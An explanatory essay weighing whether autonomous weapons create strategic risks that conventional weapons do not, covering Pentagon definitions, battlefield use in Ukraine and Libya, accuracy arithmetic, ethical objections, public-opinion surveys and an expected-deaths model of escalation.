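# Do Autonomous Weapons Create Strategic Risks That Conventional Weapons Do Not?

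## What is an autonomous weapon, and what counts as a strategic risk?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. People write its software, set the limits of its mission and decide to launch it, but nobody chooses the particular truck, radar or soldier it strikes. Armed forces have for decades used defences that arguably fit this description, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. Forces in Ukraine have since used the same function offensively, with cheap drones and image-recognition software. Diplomats have discussed possible limits on autonomous weapons since 2013.

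Critics of autonomous weapons raise two concerns that are easy to confuse. One is individual harm, meaning death, injury or moral wrong done to the people a weapon strikes, including any wrong in leaving the decision to kill to a machine. The other is strategic risk, meaning a change in the probability or scale of war, escalation, mass killing or seizure of power, beyond the direct effects of a single attack. Either can exist without the other. For example, a drone that killed fewer bystanders than an artillery shell could still make war between nuclear powers more likely.

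Either complaint also has to be judged against the weapon an army would otherwise use. An army without autonomous drones usually still fights, with shells or drones flown by hand, and those have victims and strategic effects of their own.

### The American definition and its revision

The term "autonomous weapon" has no settled meaning, but much of the debate starts from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Its definition covers any weapon that, after someone has switched it on, can choose targets and engage them "without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. Selecting one can be quite mechanical. To pick a specific target, software compares data from a camera or radar receiver with its patterns for a class of targets that people chose beforehand, such as tanks or a certain type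 of radar. If the match is close enough and the weapon is inside its permitted area and time, it attacks.

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. Software can steer the weapon, track the target and even time the shot, and the weapon is still semi-autonomous because the distinction depends on who selects the target.

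This line is not always clear. The July 2026 Just Security analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether a person has still selected the targets. The weapon might move from one legal category to the other in mid-flight, with no change to its software.

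Academic writers more often speak of a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has approved. With a human on the loop, it attacks without waiting for approval while a supervisor watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to what the Pentagon calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The directive still counts the supervised weapon as autonomous. The supervisor can stop an attack only if there is enough time and a working communications link.

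American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, stressed that the 2012 version of the Defense Department's directive neither banned them nor required a human in the loop. Like its predecessor, the 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define which levels are appropriate. It also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. In 2016 American diplomats said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgment varies with the setting.

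On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews thereafter. That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether a new text has come out. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the existing review process into law. The 2023 definition is still the most useful starting point because it classifies weapons by what they do rather than by the technology inside them.

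### Five kinds of weapon

The table sets out five kinds of weapon by who chooses the particular target, when, and whether anyone can call off the attack.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | When | Can anyone call off the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided munition: a shell, rocket or bomb that cannot correct its course after firing or release | A person, often as a location on a map | Before firing | No |
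| Guided munition: steers to a target or location that a person chose | A person | Usually before launch | Usually not, though some missiles accept new orders in flight |
| Remotely operated weapon: uncrewed, with a distant operator who orders each attack | The operator, typically watching video | Up to the last seconds | Yes, while the link holds |
| Single autonomous weapon | Software, within a class of targets that people set | After activation, perhaps much later | Only with a link and an attentive supervisor |
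| Networked autonomous weapons | Software, possibly dividing targets among many weapons | After activation, with changes as the attack unfolds | Perhaps all at once through a shared link, perhaps not at all |

An autonomous weapon differs from a shell in how much time can pass between the last human decision and the strike, and in how outdated the information behind that decision can become. Human control does not decline steadily across the table, since a gunner cannot recall a shell and a pilot cannot recall an unguided bomb. But a shell lands soon after it is fired, so the gunner's knowledge of the target has little time to go out of date. An autonomous weapon may search for a long time, during which a battle can end, a truce can begin, or a column of refugees can take the place of a column of trucks.

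"Fire-and-forget" missiles are hard to place in the table. Some lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody can correct them. The Pentagon still counts these as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures to ensure that only the selected target is likely to be in the seeker's view. So the same missile could be semi-autonomous over an empty sea but closer to autonomous when other ships are nearby.

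Networked autonomous weapons share software, data or commands. When they coordinate their movements and attacks, they form a swarm. In an early demonstration in October 2016, the Pentagon flew 103 Perdix micro-drones that made collective decisions and adjusted their formation in flight. The demonstration tested coordination and involved no attack.

There is also a dispute about which parts of a network count as the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the definition should cover command software as well as the drones and munitions under it. If a program merges sensor reports, picks the targets and assigns a drone to each, then the program makes the choice, even if the drones are simple. This seems logically right, since the Pentagon's test is about who selects the target. It would also make the category cover a good deal of software, though most people still picture an autonomous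 weapon as a flying robot.

### Landmines, ship defences and the word "automatic"

Someone lays a landmine, and the victim sets it off, possibly years later, with no operator involved. Nobody chooses that victim, and an ordinary mine cannot be recalled. A mine would qualify as autonomous on a loose reading of the Pentagon's definition, but the directive excludes mines by name. The exclusion has a substantive basis, because a pressure plate barely identifies a target, responding only to weight, and the mine cannot go looking for one. A mine ranks at the top of the scale, above most drones, if autonomy means lack of human control after activation, but near the bottom if it means capability.

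Automatic ship defences are harder to classify. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, can detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire without waiting for a sailor, who may be too slow. The Pentagon treats such defences as operator-supervised autonomous weapons, but it exempts them from senior review when they protect crewed vessels or bases against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects rather than people.

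Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, prefer to call defences against incoming munitions "automatic". These defences are stationary or fixed to a ship or trailer, and they repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits against inanimate targets. They use "autonomous" for weapons that operate for longer in open and changing surroundings and attack many kinds of target, including people. Altmann and Sauer concede that there is a considerable grey area. Some defences already direct fire at the source of an incoming shell, where there is usually a gun crew.

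This distinction, however, concerns a weapon's surroundings more than its mechanism, since both kinds of weapon sense, compare and fire. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar transmitters, is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, yet Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that autonomous weapons were "not yet operational". The functional definition is better for deciding what counts as an autonomous weapon. But Altmann and Sauer are right that surroundings matter for risk, so we can learn only a little about drones that roam near a contested border from the record of guns that defend a ship against missiles.

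### Strategic stability

Strategic stability exists when no side feels pressed to strike first or escalate unless it has deliberately chosen war. It has two parts. Arms-race stability means that rivals have no incentive to keep answering each other's deployments with more of their own. Crisis stability means that they have no incentive to attack quickly during a confrontation, before anyone has had time to check the facts.

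The standard Cold War example is the missile with several warheads, each of which can hit a different target. Suppose two rivals each keep 100 missiles in silos, and one warhead has a 70% chance of destroying a silo. Two warheads then have a 91% chance, since both must fail for the silo to survive (1 − 0.3² = 0.91). If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who aims two at every silo can cover only 50 silos. Neither side gains by striking first, because the attack uses up the attacker's entire force and destroys about 45 missiles, leaving the victim with about 55.

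If each missile carries ten warheads, twenty missiles carry 200, enough to aim two at each of the 100 silos. The attacker destroys about 91 missiles and keeps 80 of its own. The victim's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, falls to about nine missiles. Both governments can calculate this, so each has a reason to fire first, or at least to launch on warning, in the 10 to 30 minutes before enemy warheads arrive. Altmann and Sauer recount that the new missiles greatly increased fears of a first strike, and that errors in early-warning systems fed scares about accidental nuclear war. Those scares influenced the decision to give priority to cutting missiles with several warheads.

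A missile with ten warheads creates more strategic risk than a missile with one because each side can expect to gain more by striking first. Each warhead does the same damage in either case, and the risk doesn't depend on a malfunction. This example doesn't show that autonomous weapons have a similar effect, but a claim that they create strategic risk has to identify a mechanism of this kind.

The two parts of stability also affect each other. An arms race can produce weapons that make crises more dangerous, as it did here. Fear of a first strike can in turn intensify an arms race, as when states put nuclear missiles on submarines to protect them from attack.

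Two terms describe how a conflict can grow without anyone wanting it to. Accidental escalation follows from an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction. An armed drone might misclassify a fishing boat as a warship and sink it, and the boat's government might retaliate. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act that one side did not expect the other to see as escalatory. A commander might order an attack on air-defence radars without knowing that the enemy also uses them to watch for nuclear missiles. Better testing would reduce the risk of accidental escalation but do little about inadvertent escalation, because in that case the weapon hits its intended target. The Pentagon's directive is concerned with "unintended engagements", and so mainly with accidental escalation.

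### What is in use in late 2026

Most of the drones in Ukraine are remotely operated. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, and that a single hit by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, requires three to six people. Software for recognising targets and assisting navigation is already routine. Some of the automation controls only movement, so a robot can navigate by itself without choosing what to shoot. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian brigade tested autonomous navigation for ground robots in combat.

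The categories are hardest to tell apart during final guidance. Jamming often cuts a drone's radio link, so manufacturers add software that keeps following a target after the pilot has marked it. With earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, the operator flew the munition and gave up control only for the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final targets on their screens, although the drones could continue after losing the signal. In effect, these are remotely operated weapons that become guided munitions in their last moments, after a person has chosen the target.

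A weapon can also be capable of more autonomy than its operators use. Anduril, an American arms company, makes Altius drones that can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission without help. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator decided whether each attack went ahead.

The best-known claim of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters in 2020, with no data connection between the drone and its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted as a fully autonomous weapon. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. The missing connection does not settle the matter, because a homing missile has none either. Without knowing whether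 somebody had picked out the convoy before launch, we can call the Libyan case only a possible first autonomous attack.

The evidence from Ukraine is stronger, though far from complete. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a drone Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous munition, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. The think tank CSIS says in one place that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy, though Russia has come closest, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. This inconsistency may arise partly because CSIS's end-to-end standard is demanding, since it also requires the drone to plan its route, navigate without GPS and decide how to strike. A weapon could fail that standard and still be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, which concerns only selecting and engaging targets.

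Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators recovered an Nvidia computing module and readable object-recognition code from the drone's wreckage. In early December, Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relayed research by the Ukrainian outlet AIN and the investigators Molfar on a strike against Kyiv on 2 December. The drones in that strike used autonomous guidance, and some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, using small computers that cost about $100. This does not show that the drones over Kyiv chose their own targets. Another analyst in the same newsletter describes the daytime raids on the city as a way to calibrate optical guidance for the final approach, a more limited function than choosing a target.

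Russia has probably used autonomous weapons in the Pentagon's sense. But the reports come largely from one side of the war, and wreckage is better evidence of a drone's capabilities than of what it did on its last flight, because the same recognition module can pick a target or follow one that a pilot has marked.

There are no public reports of US offensive weapons that operate without human approval of targets, although the Pentagon has not directly denied deploying any. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), there was also no public evidence as of April 2026 that the Pentagon used any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon. Budgets suggest a move towards more autonomy. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines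 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the next step, a timetable for a command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

Armed swarms that choose their own targets are further off. Ukraine's Delta software already links drones, sensors and units across the front, but people still decide when to attack. CSIS uses the phrase "truly autonomous networked warfare" only for autonomous weapons coordinated by autonomous software, which it treats as still to come. Many of the larger strategic claims are about this combination, so for now arguments for them have to rely mainly on wargames, models and analogies with older weapons.

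## For the person attacked, is an autonomous weapon worse than an unguided bomb?

An unguided bomb often lands some distance from where the crew aimed, and it kills whoever is nearby. An autonomous weapon usually steers itself, so it is less likely to miss and kill people near its target, but its software may pick the wrong target. Some critics also believe that killing by software is wrong, however rarely the software makes a mistake.

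### Accuracy and bystanders

The usual measure of a bomb's accuracy is its circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle around the target within which half the bombs fall. Suppose that a bomb destroys everything within a lethal radius r and nothing outside it, and that the bombs scatter around the target in a bell curve that is the same in every direction. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, gives the chance that one bomb hits as:

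P = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

If r equals the CEP, P is 50%, as the definition requires. For a bomb with a lethal radius of 20 m and a CEP of 100 m, the ratio is 0.2 and its square is 0.04, so P is about 2.7%. If bombs fall independently, the chance that all of them miss is 0.9727 raised to the power of the number of bombs, which first drops below 10% at the 84th bomb.

| CEP | Chance that one bomb hits | Bombs needed for a 90% chance |
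|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2.7% | 84 |
| 30 m | 27% | 8 |
| 5 m | over 99.99% | 1 |

The two lower rows match the JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. The U.S. Air Force gives its CEP as 5 m or less with GPS and 30 m or less when GPS is unavailable. Jamming the satellite signal could therefore raise the number of bombs needed from one to eight.

A bystander 100 m from the target has about a 1.4% chance of being killed by each of the 84 unguided bombs, and about a 69% chance of being killed by the full set. The single guided bomb, with a CEP of 5 m, poses practically no risk to that person. The model slightly understates the guided bomb's danger because it uses a fixed lethal radius, while real fragments fly farther and the danger tapers off gradually. But one explosion near the target is still much safer for bystanders than 84 scattered over several city blocks.

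This benefit, however, comes entirely from guidance, not autonomy. A guided bomb sent to coordinates that a person chose is just as accurate, and so is a drone with a pilot watching through its camera. The accuracy argument therefore supports autonomous weapons only when the alternative is an unguided weapon. Sometimes it is, because an army without autonomous drones may go back to unguided shells if jamming cuts its pilots' links to their drones.

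### An accurate weapon and the wrong target

The formula gives the chance that a weapon hits its aim point, but the aim point may be wrong. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile struck a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a US military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The strike reportedly relied on outdated targeting data. According to Just Security, buildings on the same block used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards were a lawful target.

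*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) attributes the attack to a basic fault that is not specific to artificial intelligence, although it treats the attack as a lesson about AI in targeting. The site had changed and nobody had adequately updated the intelligence record, so a more accurate missile would only have been more certain to hit the school.

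Washburn's notes call this kind of mistake a bias error, meaning an error common to all the shots, such as a wrong location for the target. The impacts are tightly grouped in the wrong place, and firing more shots at the same point does little to correct the error. If a military misidentifies one target in twenty, even a weapon that never misses will strike the wrong people in 5% of its attacks, and improving the CEP will not lower that figure.

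An autonomous weapon leaves part of this step to software, which could prevent some mistakes and cause others. A weapon that examined the site on arrival might detect that a barracks had become a school. It might also misclassify a school bus as a troop carrier even when the intelligence was correct. A recognition fault in software that many weapons share would act as a bias error for all of them. So for people near the target, an autonomous weapon is better than an unguided bomb if the deaths it avoids by steering outnumber those it causes by misidentification. The CEP figures suggest that this test is not hard to meet when the alternative is a heavy bombardment, but it is much harder when the alternative is a drone with an attentive pilot.

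### Dignity

The dignity objection holds that a machine cannot understand what a human life is worth or what it means to end one, so when it selects a person to kill, it treats that person as an object. This objection applies even if the machine makes no mistakes. Its best-known advocates include the philosopher Peter Asaro, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In 2024 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, warned of technology that reduces targets "to data points" (quoted in Lushenko, 2025, *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*). A soldier might see that an enemy is wounded or very young and hold fire, but someone an algorithm has selected has nobody to appeal to.

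Most of this is also true of an unguided bomb, which understands nothing about the people it kills. Its victims cannot appeal to the crew, who may never see them. If the wrong is the lack of understanding at the moment of death, killing with bombs and shells has always involved it, and an army that replaced them with autonomous drones would add no new wrong.

A defender of the objection can reply that an autonomous weapon singles out its victim, whereas with a bomb, a person decides to attack a place and chance determines exactly where the bomb lands. The difference is real, but it's hard to see why it should make the bomb less objectionable. Dying because the wind carried a bomb 80 m to the left does not seem more dignified than dying because software matched one's outline to a pattern. The objection is stronger when an autonomous weapon replaces a rifle or a remotely operated drone, because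 the person operating those looks at the victim and sometimes decides not to shoot.

Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, doubts that even soldiers deliberate much. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bogosian points out that infantry often fire at positions rather than at individuals, and that rules of engagement are a kind of algorithm that soldiers memorise. In an artillery strike, nobody in the chain deliberates about whether the killing is moral. An observer requests fire on a set of coordinates. A fire direction centre checks the risk to civilians and friendly troops, then passes the firing angle to the gun crews, who fire.

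This is a persuasive description of artillery, and it weakens the idea that soldiers weigh each death. But Bogosian concludes too quickly from it that killing by soldiers is "not really any better". Each person in the chain can still stop the attack if something looks wrong, for instance if the observer sees children walk into view. People seldom use that power, and it may matter mostly in the rare cases where they do.

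Having a human approve each attack adds little dignity to the victim's death if that person approves whatever the software proposes. It is uncertain that operators would use their own judgment. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which participants trusted a robot's advice too much when trying to tell enemy combatants from civilians in unclear images.

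The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a narrower objection in 2015. They argued that moral judgment cannot be written down as a list of rules, so a machine cannot replicate it. Even if a machine made the same choices as a good soldier, or better ones, they argued, it could not make them for the right reasons, so its killings would be morally deficient in at least one respect. This explains better than the argument from dignity why someone might reject an autonomous weapon but accept a bomb, because a bomb isn't meant to replace human judgment. But it is a fairly weak objection in practice, because a large reduction in civilian deaths could plausibly outweigh a defect in one respect.

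### Responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons would leave nobody responsible for wrongful deaths. In his view, a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks soldiers who are surrendering. It would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a choice that neither could foresee or control. Blaming the machine makes no sense, since it isn't a moral agent and nobody can meaningfully punish it. If none of the three can be held responsible, it is wrong to use the weapon.

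Some critics doubt that a just war depends on finding an accountable individual for each death. Others say that under existing rules, a programmer or commander who disregarded the law of war in designing or launching the weapon is accountable for what followed. The political theorist Marcus Schulzke notes that armies already share responsibility up and down the chain of command. Bogosian similarly argues that when soldiers kill innocent people by mistake, the blame often goes to the commander who had improper procedures in place, and that it could go to an engineer in the same way.

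If only half of a bomber's unguided bombs land within 100 m of the aim point, the bombardier can't foresee or control which house a bomb will hit. We still hold the crew's commanders responsible for the people inside, because they knew roughly how widely the bombs would scatter and chose to drop them near houses. By the same reasoning, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon with a measured error rate is responsible for the errors that result.

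Responsibility becomes hard to assign when nobody knows the weapon's error rate. Software that has learned from examples can fail in ways its makers did not expect, particularly in surroundings unlike those they tested it in. A commander who launches it anyway may be reckless, and therefore responsible. But if the weapon fails after tests that looked thorough, there may be no one to blame. Sparrow's gap therefore exists, but it is narrower than his argument suggests, and better testing and record-keeping would shrink it further. Human control doesn't guarantee accountability either. People were responsible for the targeting in the Minab strike, and Human Rights Watch was still calling for accountability afterwards.

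### Distinction and proportionality

Under the law of war, the principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to spare fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Sharkey and others doubt that a machine can apply either principle. Recognising a rifle takes only pattern matching, but a farmer may carry a rifle, and telling a soldier with raised hands from one taking aim requires an understanding of surrender. Proportionality is harder still because it requires weighing civilian lives against the military value of a target such as a bridge.

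An unguided bomb can do neither of these things, and it doesn't need to, because the people who drop it make both judgments beforehand about a particular place. The people who launch an autonomous weapon have to make them about a whole class of targets over an area and a period of time, and the software has to handle whatever they can't settle in advance. How much that is depends heavily on the mission. It is little if the weapon targets radar transmitters in the open sea, but nearly everything if it targets armed men in a town.

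Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, believes that machines could eventually follow the rules of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure. It can also combine data from several sensors faster than a person can, and it feels neither fear nor anger. With funding from the US Army, Arkin set out to build software that would keep a weapon within the rules of war. *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007) calls this software an "artificial conscience".

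There is little public evidence on whether Arkin is right. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, wrote that no technology yet distinguished lawful from unlawful targets as well as human judgment. They also mention several incidents in which the Patriot, a highly automated air-defence system, mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. Image recognition has improved since then, but good scores on test images are weak evidence of how well a system would work in a town full of people who are trying not to look like soldiers. Arkin's argument is also limited because, if software is better than a frightened soldier at recognising civilians, an army could use it to warn the soldier or block the shot, and leave the choice of target with a person.

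### Fear of error or objection in principle?

Public opinion has some legal relevance because the Martens Clause, which appears in the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners argue that unpopular weapons violate the clause, but lawyers disagree about how to read it. Surveys can show whether the dignity objection is what bothers people, though not whether it is correct.

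Simple polls find substantial opposition. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports an Ipsos poll, commissioned by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in which 62% of respondents across 28 countries opposed the use of autonomous weapons and 21% supported it. Among opponents, about 66% said that such weapons would "cross a moral line" and about 53% said that they would be unaccountable. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons, a broader category, and 39% favoured it. Opinions shifted when the question supposed that another country was building them.

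These polls don't compare autonomous weapons with other weapons, so some of the opposition may be to war in general. Moshkina and Arkin's 2007 survey did make comparisons. On average across several military roles, 85% of respondents accepted a human soldier, 73% a robot under a soldier's control and 51% an autonomous robot. But the 430 respondents were volunteers, and more than half had experience in robotics research.

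The experiment in *Algorithmic Aversion?* is more informative. In June 2022, the researchers had 999 Americans read about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. A commander had to choose between a remotely operated drone and an autonomous one to attack a suspected training camp in a village. The researchers randomly varied what respondents were told about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, and asked which drone they preferred.

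Without any information about risk, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. Being told that the two drones were equally error-prone doubled the odds of choosing it, which implies that support rose to roughly 13%. When the remotely operated drone was modestly more error-prone, the odds were ten times higher than at equal risk (odds ratio 10.2), which implies support of about 60%. A still larger accuracy advantage for the autonomous drone made no significant further difference.

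Fear of error clearly matters. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55% of the time and the remotely operated one about 37%. But most people still preferred the human pilot when the risks were equal, so fear of error cannot be the whole explanation. The result at equal risk doesn't show how strong that preference was, since even a slight preference for a human will decide between options that are otherwise the same. The preference was probably often slight, because a modest difference in risk won over so many people.

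The researchers found less support for the other two objections. Telling respondents that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not significantly change their choice, although 57% of a further sample of 1,037 thought legal accountability harder to establish for an autonomous drone. To study dignity, the researchers asked 836 of the original respondents a month later, among other things, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans and whether an automated execution device would violate prisoners' dignity. Those who showed more concern for dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many chose it anyway when the piloted drone was even modestly more error-prone. In the sample of 1,037, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a computer program and being killed by a human, but 41% thought death by computer program less ethical, so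 some people evidently object on principle without thinking of it as a matter of dignity.

An aversion to autonomous weapons themselves, apart from the deaths they cause, would not be unusual. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) asked 1,046 Americans to compare military strikes that varied in weapon type, effectiveness and expected civilian deaths. Deaths mattered most, but even when deaths were equal, respondents preferred some weapons to others, with cyber attacks the most preferred and nuclear weapons the least. The experiment did not include autonomous weapons.

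In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and methods fixed in advance, in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of error moved opinion in much the same way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, and support for using autonomous weapons was higher in China than in the other three countries.

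*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular use in every country, though its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with support for military AI as a whole (a standardised coefficient of −0.02). It did predict lower support for the autonomous system (−0.17), but believing that AI benefits society predicted higher support much more strongly (0.74). The association with moral opposition is surprisingly weak, given that one of the statements used to measure that opposition was that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. Respondents may have objected less because the system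 was defensive.

*Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) likewise found in two American surveys that moral conviction was common, but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all on whether the weapons would protect civilians. Proof that autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes would probably win over many opponents but leave a minority who would object at any level of accuracy.

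## How can harm to victims be separated from danger to the world?

A weapon that spares bystanders may still make war more likely, and a short calculation keeps the two effects apart. For two rivals with nuclear weapons, the number of deaths to expect from war between them in a given year is

E = p × C + p × q × N

Here p is the probability that war breaks out that year, C is the number of people killed in the conventional fighting, q is the share of such wars that turn nuclear, and N is the number of people killed by the nuclear attacks. The first term covers conventional deaths, and the second covers a nuclear catastrophe.

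C counts individual harm only in the form of deaths, including those of the people the weapon strikes. Strategic risk enters mostly through p and q. A weapon that reliably distinguishes soldiers from civilians lowers C, but it raises p if it makes a government more willing to attack, and it may raise q if it makes a rival fear for the safety of its missiles. These effects can occur together, so instability may grow while civilian casualties fall, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*.

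### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the two rivals have a 2% chance of war each year, a conventional war between them kills 50,000 people, and 1% of such wars turn nuclear and kill 50 million more.

| Case | Chance of war (p) | Conventional deaths per war (C) | Share turning nuclear (q) | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing weapons | 2% | 50,000 | 1.00% | 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000 |
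| New weapons cut conventional deaths by 30% | 2% | 35,000 | 1.00% | 700 + 10,000 = 10,700 |
| They also make nuclear escalation slightly likelier | 2% | 35,000 | 1.03% | 700 + 10,300 = 11,000 |
| They make war slightly likelier instead | 2.056% | 35,000 | 1.00% | 720 + 10,280 = 11,000 |

A 30% cut in conventional deaths would be a major humanitarian gain, saving an expected 300 lives a year. Either a rise in the nuclear share from 1.00% to 1.03% or a rise in the yearly chance of war from 2% to about 2.06% would cancel that gain. Even a weapon that eliminated conventional deaths would save only an expected 1,000 lives a year, and a rise in the nuclear share to 1.1% would cancel that too.

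The break-even rise in q is the fraction of conventional deaths avoided, multiplied by C/N. In the example this is 0.3 × 50,000 / 50,000,000, or 0.03 percentage points. The chance of war drops out because it multiplies both terms. The starting value of q drops out as well, but it determines how large the rise is in relative terms. If 1% of wars turn nuclear to begin with, the break-even rise is a 3% increase in the risk, which seems easy to bring about, but if only 0.01% do, the risk has to quadruple to reach break-even.

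Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, makes a similar calculation for a much larger potential death toll. Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Aguirre assumes a 0.5% to 20% chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, and a death toll of 1 to 7 billion. Raising that chance by a tenth of its value would add between 500,000 and roughly 150 million expected deaths. Aguirre thinks it exceedingly unlikely that replacing soldiers with machines would ever save as many lives.

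Aguirre's post contains an algebra slip in its formula for the net expected deaths from switching to machines. The formula multiplies the rise in the probability of nuclear war by the difference between nuclear deaths and soldiers' deaths. It should multiply the rise by nuclear deaths alone, then subtract the soldiers saved. Under the post's formula, any rise makes the machines worse, but the rise actually has to be large enough to outweigh the soldiers saved. If machines spare 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war kills a billion people, the machines are worse only if they raise the probability of nuclear war by more than 1 in 20,000. That threshold is still very low, so the post's conclusion mostly holds.

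A commenter under the post replied that wars involving states were killing about 87,000 people a year, and that if automation cut this by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. The commenter conceded that a 10% increase in the chance of nuclear war would outweigh this, but thought 10% too pessimistic. At the bottom of Aguirre's range, however, even that increase would cause only 500,000 expected deaths, fewer than automation would prevent, so the figures the two of them used can support either side.

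The same commenter warned that a lower threshold for fighting does not necessarily mean more expected deaths. This is a fair point about p, because the formula treats all wars alike. If a new weapon leads to more small clashes and fewer large wars, conflicts increase while deaths fall.

A more serious limit of this arithmetic is that it can't show whether autonomous weapons raise or lower p or q. In the invented example, the rise in q changes the average interval between nuclear wars from 5,000 years to about 4,850, a difference nobody could detect by counting wars. We could just as easily have invented a fall in q to 0.97%, which would double the new weapon's benefit to 600 lives a year. To establish the direction, we need a mechanism and some evidence that it operates. The calculation does show that we can't settle the matter with figures on accuracy alone.

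### The comparison rule

An autonomous drone is usually also precise, uncrewed and cheap, and any of these features could cause a danger that people blame on its autonomy. To find out which feature is the cause, we can replace the autonomous weapon in turn with an unguided munition, a guided munition and a remotely operated weapon, keeping the target, range and explosive as similar as possible, and ask whether the risk remains.

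If a risk is as large with a guided bomb dropped by a crewed aircraft as with an autonomous weapon, but smaller with an unguided bomb, it is a risk of precision. If it requires a weapon with nobody on board but remains when a remote pilot orders each attack, it is a risk of uncrewed weapons in general. A risk is distinct to autonomous weapons only to the extent that it is larger with them than with any of these three alternatives. A risk that already existed can therefore be partly distinct if autonomy enlarges it.

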